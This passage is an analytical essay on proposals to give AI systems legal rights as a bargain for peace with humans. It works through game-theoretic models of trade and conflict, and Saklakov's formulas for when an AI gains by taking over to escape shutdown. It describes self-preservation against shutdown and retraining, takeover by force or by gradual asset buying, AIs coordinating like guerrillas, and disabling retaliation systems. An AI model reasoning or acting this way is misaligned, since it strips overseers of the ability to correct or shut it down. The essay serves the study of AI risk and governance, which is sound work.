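Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer rights that let both sides gain. They start with an ordinary sale, in which the buyer values the goods more than the seller does. Both would gain from the sale, but each would gain more by cheating. The payoffs match Table 1, with cheating in place of attack.

A contract changes the payoffs because the victim of a breach can sue. In the paper's example, a breach by one party leaves each with a payoff of 2 after damages and legal costs. Each party now does best by keeping the contract, whatever the other does.

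A contract not to destroy each other couldn't protect humans and AIs, because after a breach there might be no court left to enforce it. But they could make smaller deals that an ordinary court could enforce. For example, an AI might design a vaccine in return for computing power to use as it likes.

AIs would also need to own property, or their owners could take whatever they earned. They would need the right to sue anyone who deliberately damaged them, or people could extort good terms from them by threatening damage. Salib and Goldstein compare this to the Portuguese Inquisition, which confiscated the wealth of its victims, many of them merchants. Foreign traders became reluctant to deal with Portuguese merchants because they couldn't recover a debt once the Inquisition had imprisoned the debtor.

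Each trade is worth only 3 to each side. If trade continues, each side will have earned 5,001 after 1,667 trades, slightly more than the 5,000 it could have gained from a successful attack, which can happen only once.

Table 8: trade over the long run (AIs' payoff first)

| | Humans keep trading | Humans attack |
|---|---|---|
| AIs keep trading | more than 5,000 each | 0, 5,000 |
| AIs attack | 5,000, 0 | 1,000, 1,000 |

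There is some evidence that trade discourages violence between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded have less religious conflict today. In a randomised experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. But peace may also make trade easier in the Indian cities, and the experiment measured votes rather than violence. In both cases, the two groups depended on each other more equally than humans and AIs might.

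### How much trade is enough?

The figure of 1,667 trades leaves out discounting. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just mean more trades before peace became the better choice, but sometimes no number of trades is enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 per trade, gaining 3 from every trade forever is worth only 300, less than the 5,000 needed. The discount factor would have to be above 0.9994 for trade to make up the 5,000.

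Humans and AIs might make thousands of trades a day, and hardly anyone discounts a payment that comes a few seconds later, so it is more useful to compare what a successful attack would yield with the gains from a year's trade. For example, if the discount factor is 0.95 per year, trade has to bring each side at least 5% of that yield every year to deter an attack. That seems possible for a large economy, but it depends on how much there is to seize.

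The model also assumes that an attacker gets 5,000 in total, however much it has already earned from trade. This assumption matters in the three-round example in the article's appendix, where trading throughout earns 12 and attacking a peaceful opponent earns 10. If a side could keep the 8 it earned from two rounds of trade and then attack, it would end up with 18, so both sides would attack in the last round and, by backward induction, earlier too. To avoid this, both sides must keep their past gains at risk or remain unsure when trade will end. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their main model needs a game with no fixed end.

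If trade is worth only slightly more than conquest, a little suspicion can be enough to ruin it, so trade must be worth considerably more to provide much safety. Table 8 shows an assurance game, in which each side should keep trading only if it thinks the other is sufficiently unlikely to attack. If a lifetime of trade is worth 5,001, a side should attack if it thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that the other will. This threshold rises to 50% if trade is worth 6,000, which takes 2,000 trades, and to about 83% if trade is worth 10,000.

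### Prisoner's dilemma or assurance game?

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that the original conflict might itself be an assurance game. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest problem to solve, but the choice between the two models affects what people should do.

Suppose attacking a peaceful opponent yields 2,000 instead of 5,000, perhaps because a fight would wreck most of what the winner hoped to take. The payoffs then match those in Table 2, in thousands, so reassurance can work. A believable promise not to delete AIs could be enough on its own. People could also help by being open about their plans or visibly limiting their ability to mount a surprise attack.

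Reassuring an AI is not enough in a prisoner's dilemma, where it would only make people an easier target. But if people wrongly assume they are in a prisoner's dilemma, they may attack an AI that would have stayed peaceful.

The two sides may have different payoffs. An AI that relies on people to run its power stations might lose by removing them, while its owner could delete it and train another. Suppose the AI has the payoffs of Table 2 and humans have those of Table 1. Humans then do best by attacking, and the AI, expecting this, attacks too. But if the law could reliably stop humans from attacking, the AI would choose peace, so rights that bind owners would solve the problem without any trade. A table that gives both sides the same payoffs leaves out this possibility.

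The case for granting rights early is also strongest in an assurance game. Salib and Goldstein suggest giving AIs rights before they are strong enough to be dangerous, so that people make the first peaceful move while it is safe. People could keep all the value of a weak AI's work, so giving the AI a share would be a convincing sign of their intentions.

Salib and Goldstein argue that people could take these rights back, because they would unite to do so after a serious AI attack. This is probably true, but it makes the rights less reliable. A peaceful AI might reasonably fear losing its rights because of what a different AI did.

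### When would an AI risk a takeover?

Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, models the AI's decision in more detail. An AI earns a reward r in every step while it runs. If it cooperates, there is a probability p in each step that people will shut it down permanently. If d is the AI's discount factor, cooperation is worth

r / (1 − d(1 − p))

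The AI can instead use one step to take control, at a one-off cost C. Nobody can shut it down after that, so takeover is worth

dr / (1 − d) − C

Suppose r is 1, d is 0.99 and p is 1%. Cooperation is then worth about 50.25 to the AI and takeover is worth 99 − C, so the AI does better by taking over if C is below about 48.7. Even a small risk of shutdown matters because the AI faces it at every step.

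The result changes a lot with the inputs. If the risk of shutdown falls to 0.1% per step, takeover benefits the AI only if it loses less than about 8 on top of the current step. If the risk stays at 1% but d is 0.9, takeover doesn't benefit the AI even if it loses only the current step, because it discounts the later steps too heavily.

The most important assumption, which Saklakov makes for simplicity, is that a takeover always succeeds. This removes the main reason a moderately powerful AI would have to hold back. Suppose instead that a failed attempt leaves the AI with nothing. With the original numbers, and no loss from the attempt itself, a takeover is then worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 51%. If the attempt itself lowers the AI's payoff by 20, the chance has to be above 71%. An AI whose chances are improving might also do best by waiting, whereas Saklakov's AI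 either attacks at once or never does.

Trade and protection from shutdown might work together. Suppose, with the same numbers, that the AI loses its trade with people if it takes over. If the risk of shutdown is 1% per step, trade has to raise the AI's reward from 1 to about 1.97 per step to make even a free takeover unattractive. If the risk is 0.1%, a rise to about 1.09 is enough. A promise not to delete AIs may be too weak on its own, as in Table 7, but it could greatly reduce the amount of trade needed to deter a takeover.

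Saklakov also argues that if people know the AI would lose nothing by taking over, they have reason to shut it down first. Peace can therefore last only if the AI would lose by attacking.

### Why the two sides might still fail to agree

Humans and AIs might go to war even if both would do better by sharing what they are fighting over. Goldstein adds several reasons why they could find it unusually hard to agree.

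People and AI systems may disagree about who would win a war. Suppose a war would destroy 20% of the resources at stake. If both sides think their chances are even, each expects to get 40% from fighting, so both would prefer any split that gives each more than 40%. But if each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, each will demand at least 56%, and no split can satisfy both.

Goldstein thinks such mistakes are likely. Nobody can convert an AI's score on a multiple-choice test into its odds of winning a war, and there has been no war between humans and AIs to learn from. AIs may also interpret the same evidence differently from people. Some people may not believe an AI could be a serious opponent, so they would see no reason to bargain with one.

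Better tests and simulated conflicts could bring the two sides' estimates closer together. But they could also show people that an AI was about to overtake them, which would give people a reason to attack while they still could.

AI capabilities might also grow in sudden jumps, and the more quickly power shifts, the harder it is for either side to trust a bargain. Goldstein therefore suggests limiting how quickly AIs improve. Even an agreement meant to make people safer could shift power. For example, an AI that accepted an off switch would find it harder to refuse the next human demand.

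If war did break out, it might be hard to contain. Goldstein models the decision to limit a war as an assurance game. Each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side limits the war, it gets 0 and the other gets 0.3. Each side should therefore hold back only if it thinks the other is at least 50% likely to do the same.

Human enemies can sometimes coordinate without talking by stopping at an obvious place, such as a coastline, which is called a focal point. They may also spare each other's cities because both have cities to lose. But AIs may have no civilians or territory to protect. Their data centres may be inside human cities, so people might be unable to attack the data centres without killing other people.

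Goldstein suggests creating similarities. People could keep military and civilian AIs separate, announce which computing centre they would destroy in return for each city destroyed, or give AIs a territory such as Antarctica. These measures would give AIs something to protect, which people could threaten. But having their own territory might make it easier for AIs to organise against people. Goldstein elsewhere recommends building AIs that think in very different ways so that they struggle to coordinate, and those differences would be harder to maintain if the AIs all lived under one AI government.

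### Could rights help AIs take control?

An AI with money could buy more computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein reply that a moderately powerful AI without rights would attack anyway, so rights can at worst delay the fight. They accept that this delay could be disastrous if the AI used the time to become so powerful that it no longer needed or feared people.

Salib and Goldstein would therefore combine rights with duties. The law could forbid AIs from improving themselves without human supervision or buying weapons and political influence. It could also require them to record how they use computing power and to give regulators copies of their weights. Fines could help enforce these rules, but only if AIs owned assets. Salib and Goldstein would not grant AIs a right to privacy, or a right to copy themselves freely or improve themselves.

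The duties seem sensible, but the claim that rights only delay a fight assumes a prisoner's dilemma. In an assurance game, an AI without rights might have stayed peaceful, and giving it money could make it dangerous for the first time.

AIs could also take control without attacking anyone. They might gradually buy most of the land and companies through sales that each benefited the seller. This would count as successful cooperation in Table 8, even though people would have less and less control over what happened to them. Rules on political influence and ownership might prevent this, but only if people could enforce them against increasingly capable AIs.

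### When AIs no longer need people

Trade protects people only while they have something to offer. Salib and Goldstein argue that people could still have something to offer even if AIs become better than them at everything. In their example, a tax lawyer can prepare her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant would need an hour and charge $300, but the lawyer can earn $500 from half an hour of other work, so she hires the accountant even though she could do the job faster herself.

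An AI might hire people for the same reason. Suppose it wants to find as many prime numbers as possible but has too few computer chips. It might pay people to maintain its machines so it could use every chip to search for primes. Since people don't need those chips to live, both sides can gain. But if the AI is short of energy, feeding and housing people uses up the resource it values most. Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then have a strong incentive to take the energy and let people die.

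The lawyer's example doesn't show that people would be safe, because it shows only that she gains more by hiring the accountant than by doing the work herself. She might gain even more by seizing the accountant's house. An AI would consider that option too, and the law would not deter it if it could overpower the courts.

Salib and Goldstein add that people could keep an attack dangerous for an AI. Even an off switch that worked only some of the time would put the AI at risk. People could also build a system that would destroy the world's ability to make advanced chips if an AI took over. Losing that ability might hurt an AI far more than it hurt people, most of whom use simpler chips. But like other weapons of retaliation, the system could go off by mistake, and an AI that found out how it worked might disable it first.

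Peace could also fail long before AIs stop needing people, if people expect that to happen. For example, if people expect an AI to stop needing them after 1,000 trades, they would earn only 3,000 by then, less than the 5,000 they would gain from a successful attack now. Trade gives the side that is growing stronger a reason to stay peaceful only while that side still benefits from it. Salib and Goldstein's claim that rights to trade avoid the problem of shifting power because both sides gain from them therefore seems too strong. This limit is probably why they also want to restrict AI self-improvement.

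### Would AIs act together?

The tables treat all AIs as one player. Critics can object that different AIs might have different goals and no government to coordinate them. Salib and Goldstein answer that the first AI of this kind might exist as millions of copies that share the same goals and could act as one. Investors might also stop funding rivals once one company succeeded.

Goldstein adds that AIs wouldn't need a government to fight. Most wars today are civil wars, and loosely organised AIs could disrupt a state much as guerrillas do. They might begin with a strike against the companies that use them, then pool money and protect each other.

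If AIs remain divided, their differences could make people safer or less safe. One aggressive AI could start a war that the others didn't want. But AIs that relied on trade would have a reason to report or restrain it, especially if people might otherwise punish them all. Their choice would depend partly on whether people could tell the guilty AI from the innocent ones.

### What if people can build AIs that accept correction?

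The most direct alternative is to build AIs that don't want to resist. An AI is corrigible if it accepts correction, including being shut down. Saklakov models an aligned AI as one that, by its own values, loses a great deal if it harms or disempowers people. In the earlier example, any loss above about 48.7 is enough to prevent a takeover, so such an AI doesn't need payment to stay peaceful.

Salib and Goldstein don't deny this. They intend their proposal for a world where developers build powerful AIs before they know how to give them reliable goals. Saklakov also warns that checking an AI's incentives may be extremely hard, because even finding the best policy in some simplified decision problems takes an impractical amount of computation. An AI that would lose by attacking may look almost the same as one that would gain slightly from it.

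Rights could therefore serve as insurance against a failure to build corrigible AIs, but they might also make that failure more likely. Developers correct AIs by retraining them, and an AI with a right to sue for deliberate damage might claim that retraining harmed it. Salib and Goldstein leave the details of such claims for later work. A misaligned AI would still have reason to resist if courts let owners retrain it whenever they liked, but if courts required its consent, people could lose their main way of fixing a mistake.
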